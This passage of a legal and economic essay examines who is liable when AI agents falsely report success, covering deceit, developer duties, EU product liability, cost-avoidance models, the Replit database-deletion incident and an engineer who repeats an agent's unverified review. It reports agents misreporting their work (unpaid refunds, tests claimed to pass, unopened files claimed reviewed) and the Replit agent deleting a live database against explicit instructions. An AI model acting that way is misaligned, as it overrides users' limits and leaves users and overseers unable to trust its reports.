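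Gervais and Nay (2026) challenge the irrelevance argument more directly in *The Phantom Agent*. They draw on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies that nobody had given them, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to Jones Walker, a US law firm, they keep this separate from the question of legal personhood. An AI would remain a thing without rights, but a court could attribute its "intentional" conduct to a developer, deployer or user. On this view, it could matter a great deal whether the agent lied or confabulated.

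The approach would treat a customer misled by an agent almost the same as one misled by a clerk. It would also make the size of a judgment depend on facts that are very hard to establish. In OpenAI's example of GPT-5.6 Sol and the unverified equation, the finding that the model knew it had not done the calculation came from another automated system's interpretation of text, though the example looks like good evidence of a lie. When a model's reasoning includes a plan to admit a failure but its final message hides the failure, a judge who used the reasoning as evidence of intention would have to find that the model meant to be honest, even though the reader received a false report.

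Gabison and Xian collect research showing that a language model's behavior can change when someone rephrases a request without changing its meaning, or even just repeats it. Courts infer a person's intention from their conduct partly because people are fairly consistent. If an agent reports a failed refund honestly when the customer writes "Did it go through?" and falsely when she writes "Has it gone through?", it is hard to say what the agent intended.

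Companies would also have a reason to prefer models that keep no readable reasoning, since the reasoning could become evidence of fraud. That would harm everyone who uses this reasoning to detect false reports. For now, courts would do better to limit deceit claims to cases where a person was dishonest or reckless, and accept that some customers will have to rely on negligence and consumer law.

### Whether a company can assert what nobody in it thought

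The irrelevance argument depends on treating the refund message as the airline's assertion, even though nobody there thought, wrote or approved it. Philosophers of language have asked whether this makes sense. Asserting something usually takes more than producing the words, since a parrot that squawks "the refund is paid" asserts nothing. Many philosophers hold that a speaker must intend to make the hearer believe something, and the airline's staff had no intention about this message.

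*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) begins with a machine imagined by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. The machine gathers information, draws inferences and prints its conclusions. Williams called anything that goes wrong between its internal state and the printout a breakdown, not an insincere statement, because the machine has no way of deciding to say something other than what it believes.

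Nickel solves this by dividing the authorship. The system supplies the message's content, meaning the words and what they describe. The message's force, which makes it an assertion or a promise and not just a sentence, comes from the person or company that deployed the system. Nickel calls this proxy speech and compares it to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She chooses the brand, but someone who wants to know why the family bought flour should ask him. Nickel foresaw that a company might try to disown such speech, for example by claiming that ticket sales did not reflect its intentions after its system sold airplane tickets without taking a recent price rise into account.

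Nickel's account fits the refund message well, but it can't justify holding the airline responsible. He writes that the force traces to the deployer *if* responsibility is assigned to the deployer, and that legal and institutional norms will help to settle when it is. A judge who cited him as a reason for attributing the message to the airline would therefore be partly assuming the conclusion.

Green and Michel (2022) give a more independent reason in *What Might Machines Mean?*, where they treat an assertion as a commitment. Someone who asserts a claim can be accused of error if it is false, and of something worse if it is a lie. A state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earns $50,000, even if no official has done the sum. A tax collector who writes to that person to demand the money expresses a commitment the state already had, and he speaks for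 the state as long as he keeps within its commitments. In this way, an organization can make a statement that nobody in it had thought of before.

False reports are a hard case for this account. The airline was committed to confirming only refunds it had paid, so on a strict reading the false message fell outside its commitments and was not its assertion. But Green and Michel also discuss a tax official who manipulates the figures to demand money that isn't owed, and they conclude that he has lied on behalf of the state. They must therefore mean that a proxy can speak falsely for its principal on a subject the principal assigned to it, as the airline assigned refunds to its agent. This broader reading comes close to the legal idea of holding out.

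Their account also makes some facts about the machine relevant. They describe an imaginary system that photographs speeding cars and posts letters demanding 50 euros. They doubt that it asserts anything, because it lacks the mental representations needed to have objectives. They are more willing to attribute assertions to an imaginary police robot that questions drivers and chooses between a warning and a fine. A driver who receives either demand owes the money to the same municipality, even if the difference matters to philosophers. The irrelevance argument depends only on the municipality having made a demand, whether or not its machine has performed a speech act.

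More familiar ways in which companies communicate help to show what is odd about an agent:

| | Who chose the words? | Did a person at the company approve them? | Is it the company's assertion? | When would it be a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | The spokesperson | Yes | Yes | She knows it is false |
| Form letter | The person who drafted it | Yes, in advance | Yes | Someone knows it will go out when it isn't true |
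| Bill based on a faulty meter | The drafter, except for the amount | Only the template | Yes | Someone knows about the fault and sends it anyway |
| Agent's refund message | The model | No | Yes, if the agent has that job | Someone knows such messages are false and lets them continue |

The most useful comparison is with an electricity meter. A meter asserts nothing, and if it sticks at the wrong number, it has broken down in Williams's sense. But when the electricity company's computer uses that number to send a bill for $4,000, the company has told its customer that she owes $4,000, although nobody there believes it or has seen the figure. Most people would find it absurd for the company to excuse itself by saying that the number came from the meter, but they would also find it unfair to call the company a liar unless it knew the meter was faulty. An AI agent chooses whole sentences, while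 the meter supplies only a number, but this doesn't seem to change either judgment.

Companies can therefore assert things that nobody in them thought, but they can't lie unless someone involved is at least indifferent to the truth. In Nickel's example, a coffee company pays engineers to make a car's navigation system direct drivers past its shops while claiming to give the fastest route. The directions are insincere by design, even though the system has no dishonest thoughts. A developer that deliberately trained an agent to claim success because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions would be in the coffee company's position. A developer that rewarded convincing reports without realizing that some were false would not be, although it may have been negligent.

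### What the agent's internal state can still show

Evidence about what happened inside the agent can still help a court decide which human made a mistake. If the payment tool returned an error and the model wrote that the refund had gone through, the fault probably lies in the model's training or in the airline's failure to check its messages. If the tool returned "success" for a payment that had failed, the model accurately reported the tool's output, and the fault is in the airline's or its payment company's software. If the error message had dropped out of the text available to the model because the conversation was too long, the firm that built the program around the model should have kept it. A court can use this evidence without deciding whether the agent had beliefs, because it only needs to know what information reached the model and what the model wrote next.

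Engineers need similar evidence to choose a repair. An agent that has no information about the payment should check it before writing, and retraining the agent to be more honest would achieve little. If an agent has the right information and still reports success, the developer has to change what its training rewards or monitor the model's internal activity, as Xu and colleagues did. The airline can block both kinds of false message without knowing which kind it has, by comparing each message with its payment records.

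The agent's state of mind might also matter to moral blame. Green and Michel cite experiments by Markus Kneer in which people were willing to say that a machine had lied and had done something wrong. The customer may well feel this way about the airline's agent. Green and Michel allow for a non-moral norm against false assertion, and Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for its assertions. If future systems have beliefs and intentions, Nickel's view will be harder to defend, and blaming a system for a lie may become sensible.

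Even if the agent deserved blame, it would not follow that the airline owes any less. Nobody thinks an employer should escape a claim because its clerk was wicked and deserved all the blame. Calling the agent a liar also risks excusing people who did wrong. A manager who read fifty complaints about missing refunds and left the agent running has done something wrong by any ordinary moral standard, and saying "the AI lied to our customers" helps him shift the blame to the agent.

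## What the model developer owes

The airline's agent runs on a model that another company trained, and that training may be why the agent reports refunds it never paid. The refund customer could sue the developer directly for her $155, or she could sue the airline, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. Both routes are available only in limited circumstances, and one of the airline's ways of recovering the money works only if the customer could have sued the developer herself.

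### Suing without a contract

The customer has no contract with the developer, so her natural claim is negligence. The main obstacle is that her loss is purely economic, and English negligence law generally doesn't compensate such losses. The standard example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), in which contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting steel. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal damaged in the furnace and the profit lost on that metal, but not for the profit on four more melts it couldn't carry out without power.

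Judges worry that one careless act can cost an enormous number of people money, and they expect people to protect themselves through contracts or insurance. That worry applies strongly to a developer whose model serves thousands of businesses. But it is unreasonable to expect the customer to protect herself this way, since she can't negotiate with the developer, though she does have a contract with the airline.

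She could avoid this limit by showing what Bristows' *Can AI be sued* calls a "special relationship" with the developer, but *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) shows how hard that is. An investor relied on a company's audited accounts when buying shares, then claimed the accounts were wrong. The auditors could foresee that investors would read the accounts, but the House of Lords held that they owed this investor no duty. The audit was meant to let shareholders supervise the company, not to help investors choose shares. The developer has a weaker connection to the airline's customer than the auditors had to the investor, because it neither wrote nor approved the refund message.

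American courts limit claims for economic loss. California's AB 316 stops a developer from arguing in its defense that the model acted autonomously, but it does not remove that limit.

### The UKJT's view of developers

According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Businesses can use such a model in so many ways that a claimant may struggle to show the developer should have foreseen a particular use.

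This reasoning protects the developer less than it might seem, because customer service is one of the most obvious uses of an AI agent. A developer would do better to argue that it never assumed responsibility for the customer's money than that it could not have foreseen the false message.

A software firm that builds a refund agent on the developer's model is more exposed to liability. In the UKJT's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans, the tool's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors that radiologists would find hard to detect and that would cause harm. False refund messages fit this description well. But a missed tumor causes physical harm, so the example does not establish a duty to protect customers from financial loss.

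The UKJT also suggests that a firm may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has released updates to address risks. It relies on *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners whose coins had allegedly been stolen. A developer might therefore seem to increase its legal risk by retraining its model to make fewer false reports, but A&O Shearman argues that withholding updates would be riskier, because a court might find a duty anyway and treat the missing update as a breach.

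Lawyers draw different conclusions from the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for an AI's foreseeable autonomous acts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that a developer's risk of liability grows as its system does more without human input. A&O Shearman report a more cautious passage, according to which courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops. The UKJT's phrase "a developer and/or deployer" does not specify which company should pay, and neither passage removes the limit on economic loss.

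Pinsent Masons also quote the UKJT's remark that the more general-purpose an AI is, the more extreme the circumstances must be before liability arises. The remark concerns bad actors who misuse an AI, so it helps the developer little when an airline has used an agent for its intended purpose.

Even if the developer owed the customer a duty, she would have trouble proving that its carelessness caused her loss. She normally has to show that she would probably have avoided the loss if the defendant had taken care. Suppose better training would have prevented 30% of the agent's false reports. On that figure alone, there is only a 30% chance that it would have prevented hers, so her claim against the developer fails. If a check against the payment records would have prevented 90%, she can easily prove causation against the airline.

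She might overcome this with an experiment. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT expects that simulations comparing different inputs or safeguards could help prove causation. An expert could rerun her conversation many times on a better-trained model. If that model usually reported that the refund had failed, she would have evidence about her own case rather than only an average. She could also ask the court to extend *Fairchild* (2002), where claimants succeeded by proving that the defendants had materially increased the risk of harm, but courts have not applied that approach outside personal injury.

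### Whether a lost refund comes under product liability

Under product liability, the customer would not have to prove carelessness. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats pure software, according to A&O Shearman.

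The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes much further by treating software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

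A lost refund still falls outside the Directive. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, state that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. This excludes the $686, the $120 price rise and the $35 overdraft fee. The customer keeps any claim she has in contract or negligence, because the Directive does not change those rules.

A false report could still lead to a product claim if it caused another kind of damage. Suppose an agent tells a woman that it has copied her family photos to a backup drive, so she wipes her phone and loses them. The Directive covers the destruction of data, including the cost of restoring it, but she could not claim that cost if she could download the photos again for free. An agent that falsely told a patient it had ordered his medicine could cause physical injury, which the Directive also covers.

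Businesses get much less protection. The Directive compensates only human beings, and it doesn't cover data they use professionally, even if they also use that data privately. An employer that lost customer records after a coding agent falsely reported backing them up would have to rely on its contract.

The developer might also argue that the false backup report is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the older EU rules in 2021, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because its health column contained harmful advice. But the newspaper only printed advice, whereas the agent was supposed to copy the photos, so the woman can argue that the defect is in software that failed to copy them and then reported success. If the backup company had built its service on a free model released outside any commercial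 activity, she could sue the company but not the model's publisher.

### Passing the loss up the chain

If the airline pays the customer $155, it may want the developer to reimburse it. The airline's best protection would be a warranty, a promise about what the product will do. If the developer had warranted that its model would accurately report the result of every tool call, the airline could claim for breach without proving carelessness. Developers have good reason to refuse this promise because they can't control every sentence a model writes. A warranty that the model will perform as documented is easier to give but may give the airline little protection, since the documentation may disclose that the model sometimes makes false reports.

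An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's loss, helps only with the claims it covers. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which announced in 2023 that it would protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generated. A promise limited to copyright would not help an airline whose customer sues over a refund. The airline would need an indemnity for inaccurate reports, and the developer would probably insist that the airline check its payment records first.

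A cap on the developer's liability can make either promise almost worthless. Suppose the airline pays the developer an invented price of 5 cents per conversation, or $500 for 10,000 conversations. On the earlier estimate, false reports would cost customers $9,300, so a cap equal to the fees would cover about 5% of the loss. The Unfair Contract Terms Act may let the airline challenge an unreasonable cap in a developer's standard terms, but the Act often won't apply to a contract under foreign law. A court may also find the cap reasonable, because a developer that had to cover losses 18 times its fee would charge far more than 5 cents.

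The software firm between the airline and the developer can end up worse off than either. If it has agreed to cover the airline's losses up to $10,000 but can recover only $500 from the developer, it could have to pay the other $9,500 itself. A&O Shearman describe such firms as the "squeezed middle".

Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a person who is liable for damage can ask a court to make anyone else liable for the same damage pay a fair share, even if that other person never promised to. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the UKJT's example of a public hospital trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. The trust can't escape liability to an injured patient by blaming a defect in the tool, but it can seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

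That example does not carry over easily to a false refund message. The airline can get a contribution only if the developer is also liable to the customer. If the developer owed her no duty to prevent economic loss, both her direct claim and the airline's contribution claim fail. The hospital's patient has suffered a physical injury, so the developer is much more likely to have owed him a duty. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that a contract may prevent or limit contribution claims. Any refund due under the fare rules remains the airline's own debt.

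The developer can also respond that the airline should have checked the messages. According to the UKJT, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, a court assessing contributory negligence considers how much the harmed party was at fault and how much that fault contributed to the harm. The defense can reduce damages but never eliminate them. The UKJT's examples of such fault include ignoring warnings and failing to intervene when errors first appear. An airline that had read about false reports in a system card and kept sending unchecked refund messages would have done both. In a contract claim, English courts can reduce damages on this ground only if the developer's breach was also negligence in tort.

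### When the developer is also the deployer

Most of these difficulties disappear when a developer uses its own agent to serve its own customers, for example to handle refunds for subscribers. The subscriber has a contract with the developer, the agent writes in the developer's name, and the developer controls both the payment records and the model's training. The subscriber has the same claims against the developer that the refund customer has against the airline, and the developer has no separate model supplier to blame.

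A coding tool is an intermediate case. The developer sells the finished program and decides how it reports its work, but the employer using it is still the deployer. The employer has a contract with the developer, so it can recover purely economic loss if the developer broke a promise in that contract, subject to any cap. The developer can also check the tool's reports against the tool's log, whereas the company that supplied the airline's model can't check a refund unless the airline gives it access to the payment records.

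A company can also take on a manufacturer's liability by putting its brand on someone else's system. DataGuidance quotes the EU Directive's definition of a manufacturer, which includes companies that present themselves as one by putting their name on a product and companies that develop a product for their own use. A backup company that sold another firm's agent under its own name could therefore be liable for the lost photos as if it had built the agent.

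### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists who study liability usually focus more on which rule would prevent the most loss at the least cost than on who deserves to pay. The following example is invented, except for the 6% rate of false reports, which comes from Advani's data.

An airline's agent handles 10,000 conversations about refunds. It makes a false report in 600 of them, and each one costs a customer $100, for a total of $60,000. The airline could install a read-back, software that looks up the payment in the database before the message goes out, which costs $5,000 and removes 90% of the loss. The developer could improve the model's training, which costs $1,000 per deployer and removes 30%. Customers could also check their refunds themselves, which costs $30,000 in time and phone calls and removes half of the loss.

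| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining loss | Total cost | Total cost if only 0.6% of reports are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Read-back | $5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 | $5,600 |
| Better training | $1,000 | $42,000 | $43,000 | $5,200 |
| Customer checking | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $33,000 |
| Read-back and better training | $6,000 | $4,200 | $10,200 | $6,420 |

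An influential theory holds that the law should make the least-cost avoider liable, meaning the party that can achieve the lowest total cost. Gabison and Xian think this theory supports holding AI providers strictly liable, because users may be unable to find an agent's defects or change how it works. In this example, the theory favors holding the airline liable, because it can catch the false message without repairing the model. Customers are the worst choice because their checking costs as much as it saves.

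The cheapest combination also includes training, though. Once the airline has a read-back, another $1,000 spent on training prevents a further $1,800 of loss. If only the airline is liable, it will install the read-back and pay for the $6,000 of losses that remain. It would pay the developer up to $1,800 for better training, but it can influence the developer only by negotiating a contract or switching to a competitor with a more accurate model.

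Negotiation can fail because the $1,000 is only one airline's share of the training cost. If 1,000 similar businesses use the model, the training costs $1 million and saves them $1.8 million in total. No single business would pay $1 million to save $1,800, and each would prefer the others to pay. Competition could solve this, because a developer that improved its model could charge all 1,000 businesses a little more. But they would pay more only if they could tell that the model had improved.

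Making only the developer liable could be much worse, because the airline would have no financial reason to install the read-back. The total cost could then reach $43,000 unless the developer required a read-back in its contracts. Gabison and Xian cite the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who is liable at the start. They conclude that AI providers and users should divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified their rights.

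The least-cost avoider can also change as models improve. If only 0.6% of the agent's reports were false, better training alone would have the lowest total cost, $5,200, and adding a read-back would cost more than it saved.

### Liability when buyers can't see accuracy

De Chiara, Manna and Singh offer a more general economic model of this problem. An expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, chooses between a safe option worth nothing to her and a risky option worth V. With probability q, conditions are bad, and the risky option causes someone else harm H, which is greater than V, and damages the expert's reputation.

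Before choosing, the expert can buy a recommendation from an AI. With probability p, the AI is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is correct half the time. Overall, the recommendation is correct with probability (1 + p)/2. The expert can pay to check it, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.

The developer can spend money to raise p, but the expert can't see whether it has. If the expert is liable for the harm, she checks the AI whenever checking is worth the cost, because she pays for every mistake. But the developer invests nothing, because it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can observe. If the developer is liable instead, it has a reason to invest, but the expert no longer pays for the harm and has only her reputation as a reason to prevent it.

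A liable developer raises p until the next small improvement costs as much as it saves in expected damages. If the expert doesn't check, the saving per unit of p is qH/2, because conditions are bad with probability q and half of all hallucinations wrongly recommend the risky option. If she checks, the saving falls to (1 − m)qH/2, because she catches a share m of hallucinations before they do harm. Better human checking can therefore lead the developer to invest too little in accuracy.

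De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can produce higher combined profits only when it leads her to check and the AI's initial accuracy is in a middle range. Above some level of accuracy, making the developer liable is always better. Solving the model with the values they chose for one graph puts that level at about p = 0.65, where the recommendation is correct about 83% of the time before any further investment. That number depends on invented values, but the general pattern matches the refund example, where training became the better precaution once false reports were rare.

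Another option is to make the developer liable only if the expert has checked the AI. This can encourage her to do wasteful checks just to avoid liability, and a court would need proof that she had checked and perhaps of what she found. Sharing the liability gives both sides some incentive, but the developer invests less as the expert's share grows.

If buyers could observe the AI's accuracy, the expert would pay more for a better model, so making her alone liable would lead to both efficient checking and efficient investment. Published error rates could therefore partly replace developer liability. They don't yet do this well, because results for the same model vary so much between tests. Small shops, unlike large airlines, usually can't run their own tests.

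The model assumes that everyone who is harmed receives full compensation. Few people sue over $155, so both the airline and the developer have weaker reasons to prevent false reports than the model predicts.

### Herbosch's shared liability

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) also uses economic reasoning but would divide liability between the developer and the deployer. He distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI from people it harms who had no such choice. A doctor who uses an agent to read scans has made a choice, but her patient may not know that the agent exists. Leaving the patient to bear the loss would not prevent future errors, so Herbosch would give him a claim against both the doctor and the developer.

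The more a deployer knows about the agent's limits, the larger its share of responsibility would be, which would give developers a reason to disclose those limits. Herbosch rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible, but thinks their duty could come close to it in simple cases where they have all the relevant information. He is more willing to hold developers strictly liable, particularly for complex systems, but would reduce their liability when the deployer was careless. He would not excuse a developer because its agent makes fewer errors than a human, since he compares the agent with what developers could reasonably achieve.

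The refund customer resembles the patient because she couldn't check the agent's work, so under this framework she could sue both companies. If the developer had told the airline how often the model falsely reports success and how to catch these reports, the airline would bear most of the responsibility. If the developer had disclosed only a flattering result from an easy test, the developer's share would be larger.

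Herbosch doubts that contracts alone can produce this result. He points out that experiments have not adequately confirmed the Coase theorem, and that a developer can't fully inform its customers about a system whose behavior it can't predict. The criticism is fair, but it is less serious for false refund messages, because a buyer can measure how often they occur.

He also sees a case for reducing liability when an AI benefits people who don't pay for it. For example, an accident may teach a developer how to make later cars safer. But reduced liability would leave victims with more of the loss, so he suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover part of it. The case for reducing liability is weak for refund agents, whose benefits go mostly to the airline and its customers.

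Herbosch proposes that American product liability law treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a producer is liable however careful it was. This proposal might not cover false reports, which probably have more to do with what the developer rewards in training than with bad data. American product liability law also generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

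### The case for and against direct liability

The main reason to let customers sue developers is that only the developer can change how it trains the model, and its contract with a deployer may give it little reason to do so. Liability caps limit what the developer has to pay, and small businesses have little power to negotiate. Some deployers will also be unable to pay what they owe customers. For example, a small shop's agent might mislead hundreds of customers before the shop goes out of business. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, which found that it may be desirable to make a manufacturer cover the part of a loss that the product's user can't pay.

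However, the developer doesn't control the payment database and often can't tell whether a deployer has installed a read-back. If it had to compensate every misled customer, it would cover losses caused by airlines that had saved $5,000 by skipping the read-back, and it would probably raise its prices for careful airlines too. It might also stop serving small businesses whose precautions it couldn't inspect. The customer might gain little, since she probably doesn't know which model the airline used, and a second defendant would make her $155 claim more expensive to pursue.

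The arguments against direct liability for refund messages are more convincing as long as the airline can pay, because the airline controls the most effective precaution. They are much less convincing when the developer sells the whole tool and could check the agent's claims itself, or when the developer has hidden how often its model makes false reports.

Existing law deals with part of the second problem. An airline that chose a model because of an error rate the developer knew was false could sue the developer for deceit, and no cap on liability would apply. A developer that publishes no error rate is harder to hold liable. Requiring developers to publish results from a common test would help buyers compare models without weakening the airline's incentive to check its payment records.

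## Users who rely on a report or pass it to a colleague

People who use coding agents can often check a report using the files, the tests and sometimes the log, unlike the airline's customer, who could not check whether her refund had gone through. Being able to check affects how much they can recover when a false report misleads them, and how much blame they deserve when they repeat it to someone else.

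### The Replit incident

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he tried to build an app for it using an agent from Replit. Replit sells tools for "vibe coding", in which the user describes the software and the agent writes it. Gizmodo reports that Lemkin began posting about the project on July 11 and hoped to have a working app within 30 days. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* notes that Replit advertised itself on its website as "the safest place for vibe coding".

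According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the company's live database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

Besides deleting the database without authorization, the agent falsely claimed that the app's unit tests, small automatic checks of parts of a program, had passed. In posts quoted by California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Lemkin wrote that he discovered the truth when a batch of processing failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. After the deletion, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

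The claim about the tests is an ordinary false report of success. The claim about the database is stranger because it exaggerated the damage. It could have cost more, since someone who thinks their data is permanently lost may pay to rebuild it.

Most of these details come from Lemkin, and some of the most quoted come from the agent, which wrote that it had panicked. That explanation deserves little weight because the agent was also wrong about the backups. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

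Replit also announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent had lacked access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, which Replit then gave it. If that was why the agent got the answer wrong, Replit could easily have prevented the error.

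### When the misled user shares the blame

If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent $5,000 rebuilding the database, Replit could have replied that he should have read its quick-start guide. The Stack points out that the guide described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database.

In England, this would be an argument for reducing Lemkin's damages for contributory negligence. The court reduces them by the amount it considers "just and equitable", a phrase the UKJT quotes from the statute, according to Pinsent Masons. The standard example is *Froom v Butcher* (1976), in which the Court of Appeal suggested a 25% reduction for a car passenger whose injuries a seat belt would have prevented altogether. If a court thought Lemkin's failure to read the guide was about as serious and made the same reduction, he would recover $3,750.

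The UKJT thinks such a finding is less likely against a non-commercial user than a commercial one, but it doesn't exempt private individuals. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes an example in which an AI suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands, and a non-commercial user follows it despite knowing of the hazard. The UKJT would reduce his damages for the cost of recovering the car. The refund customer is in a much better position than this driver because she had no warning that the airline's confirmation was false.

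Bishop and Richards-Gaskin identify two main themes in the UKJT's discussion: the type of user and how far the user verified the output. Lemkin was building a business app, so he would count as a commercial user. Gizmodo reports that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own, so Replit could argue that Lemkin ignored early errors and should have moved his data somewhere safer.

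But Replit had designed a system that used one database for both testing and live data, and SaaStr admits it never imagined this. Replit also sold the product to people who can't program, and a commercial user like that may know as little about databases as the airline's customer knows about card payments. Courts should therefore treat the commercial label as a rough guide to what the user knew and could realistically have checked, which matters more.

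A user accused of carelessness for trusting a false report would have an answer if the supplier had meant him to rely on the agent. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), a business took a lease after the landlord's solicitors wrongly answered a question about rights that might cut the lease short. The tenant's solicitors could have discovered the problem by examining an earlier lease, but the judge refused to reduce the damages because the landlord had intended the tenant to rely on the answer. A company that advertises an agent that tests its own code would likewise have some difficulty arguing that a customer was careless to believe the test results.

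Suppliers can try to prevent this argument by telling users to check the agent's work. Replit now publishes a "shared responsibility model", under which the company is responsible for generating code, running the agent's software and backing up the databases it manages. Users are responsible for reviewing the agent's output and approving sensitive actions. Replit advises them to treat each approval as "a real review, not a click-through".

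This guidance would help Replit show that a customer ignored clear instructions, but it does not separately cover the agent's statements about its own work. It also recommends asking the agent to write tests and explain its reasoning, which is sensible if the user runs the tests himself and checks the results. If he only reads the agent's summary, he could get the same kind of false report that Lemkin did.

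### An engineer repeats the report

A user who passes on a false report can mislead someone who has even less information. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to review the 40 files of a payments service. The agent opens 25 of them and writes that it has reviewed all 40. The engineer tells the release manager that the review is complete, and the manager approves the release. A defect in one of the 15 unopened files then causes the service to charge some customers twice.

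The example is realistic, since agents tested by Smyth and colleagues left files unopened in about two-thirds of their reviews and usually didn't disclose it. The engineer didn't know about the unopened files, but how much blame she deserves still depends on what she told the manager.

| Message | What the manager will probably believe | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed it" | She read the files herself | No |
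| "The agent says it reviewed it" | The agent claimed a full review, which she hasn't confirmed | Yes |
| The agent's report, posted automatically under her name | She has read the report and accepts it | No |

Her statement "I reviewed it" is false in two ways. Not all 40 files were reviewed, though she honestly believed they had been, and she knew she hadn't done the review herself. The second falsehood matters because the manager may trust her judgment much more than an agent's. If he would have ordered another review had he known she hadn't checked the files herself, her lie contributed to the release. Her statement would have been misleading even if the agent had opened every file.

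The engineer is accurate when she tells the manager, "The agent says it reviewed it." According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT thinks a person who simply passes on information as AI-generated, without any knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The engineer seems to fit that description. The manager can also tell from her message that he may need to check the review before relying on it.

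This protection has limits. If she had seen a log showing only 25 files, she would have had relevant knowledge, and repeating the agent's claim without mentioning the log would have been a misleading half-truth. The UKJT's view also concerns only responsibility for a statement. If her job was to make sure that someone reviewed the code, she could have failed at that even though her message was true.

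The automatic post is the hardest case, because it appears under the engineer's name and the manager may see it before she does. Freshfields lists publishing an AI's output without adequate oversight, along with holding out and adoption, among the things that make liability for a statement more likely. If the engineer connected the agent to her account, she chose to let it post in her name. If her employer set up every agent this way, the employer made that choice, and it would be unfair to treat the post as her personal assurance. She would become more responsible if she read the post, realized that the manager would rely on it, and left it up.

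The software could avoid much of this confusion by labeling the post "Automatic report, not reviewed by a person" and stating how many files the agent opened. The engineer could also add a note herself, such as "The agent opened 25 files. I haven't checked the other 15." This would probably delay the release, which is the right outcome.

### Responsibility inside the firm and outside it

The manager is unlikely to sue the engineer, since the double charges cost him nothing personally. Their employer bears the cost and must decide how to treat her.

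An employee normally has a contractual duty to work with reasonable care, and in theory an English employer can sue her for breaking it. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a driver carelessly reversed a lorry into his father, who worked for the same company. The company was liable to the father, and the House of Lords held that the son had to reimburse it. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to use it against employees except in cases of collusion or willful misconduct. An engineer who repeats a false report is therefore much more likely to get a warning, or lose her job in a serious case, than to have to compensate her employer.

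Whether she deserves discipline depends partly on the team's customs. In some teams, "reviewed" means a person has read the code, while in others everyone knows an agent did the review. A firm that never explained which it meant has a weak case for punishing her. Severe punishment could also make false reports harder to find, because engineers would have a reason to hide their use of agents. Many software companies investigate failures without assigning personal blame so that people will describe their mistakes honestly. That approach is sensible for an engineer who trusted a convincing report, but less so for one who wrote "I reviewed it" when she knew she hadn't.

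Customers who were charged twice have a claim against the company, which couldn't avoid liability by blaming the engineer. According to Whittaker, the rules on vicarious liability apply to an employee's use of AI as they do to any other staff conduct.

But vicarious liability requires that the engineer herself wronged the customers. She never spoke to them, and their loss is purely economic, so she may not have owed them a duty of care in negligence. They would usually have a better claim in contract, because the company had no right to take the second payment. If the engineer had assured a business customer in writing that her team had reviewed all 40 files, and the customer had relied on this, the company could be liable for her careless statement.

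Employees can occasionally be personally liable to outsiders. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a surveyor negligently valued a house for a mortgage lender and signed the report. His employer had failed financially, so the buyer sued him instead and won. Such liability would be unusual for an engineer who sends an internal message, but it is a real risk for professionals who sign reports that members of the public will use.

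### Professionals who sign the work

Professionals can less easily excuse a false report by saying they only passed it on, because clients pay them for their judgment. A&O Shearman reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a professional who doesn't tell a client where they have used AI may be in breach of duty. But disclosure doesn't replace the duty to oversee the output. A lawyer who writes "The AI says these cases support you" has disclosed the source, but still has a duty to check whether the cases do support the client.

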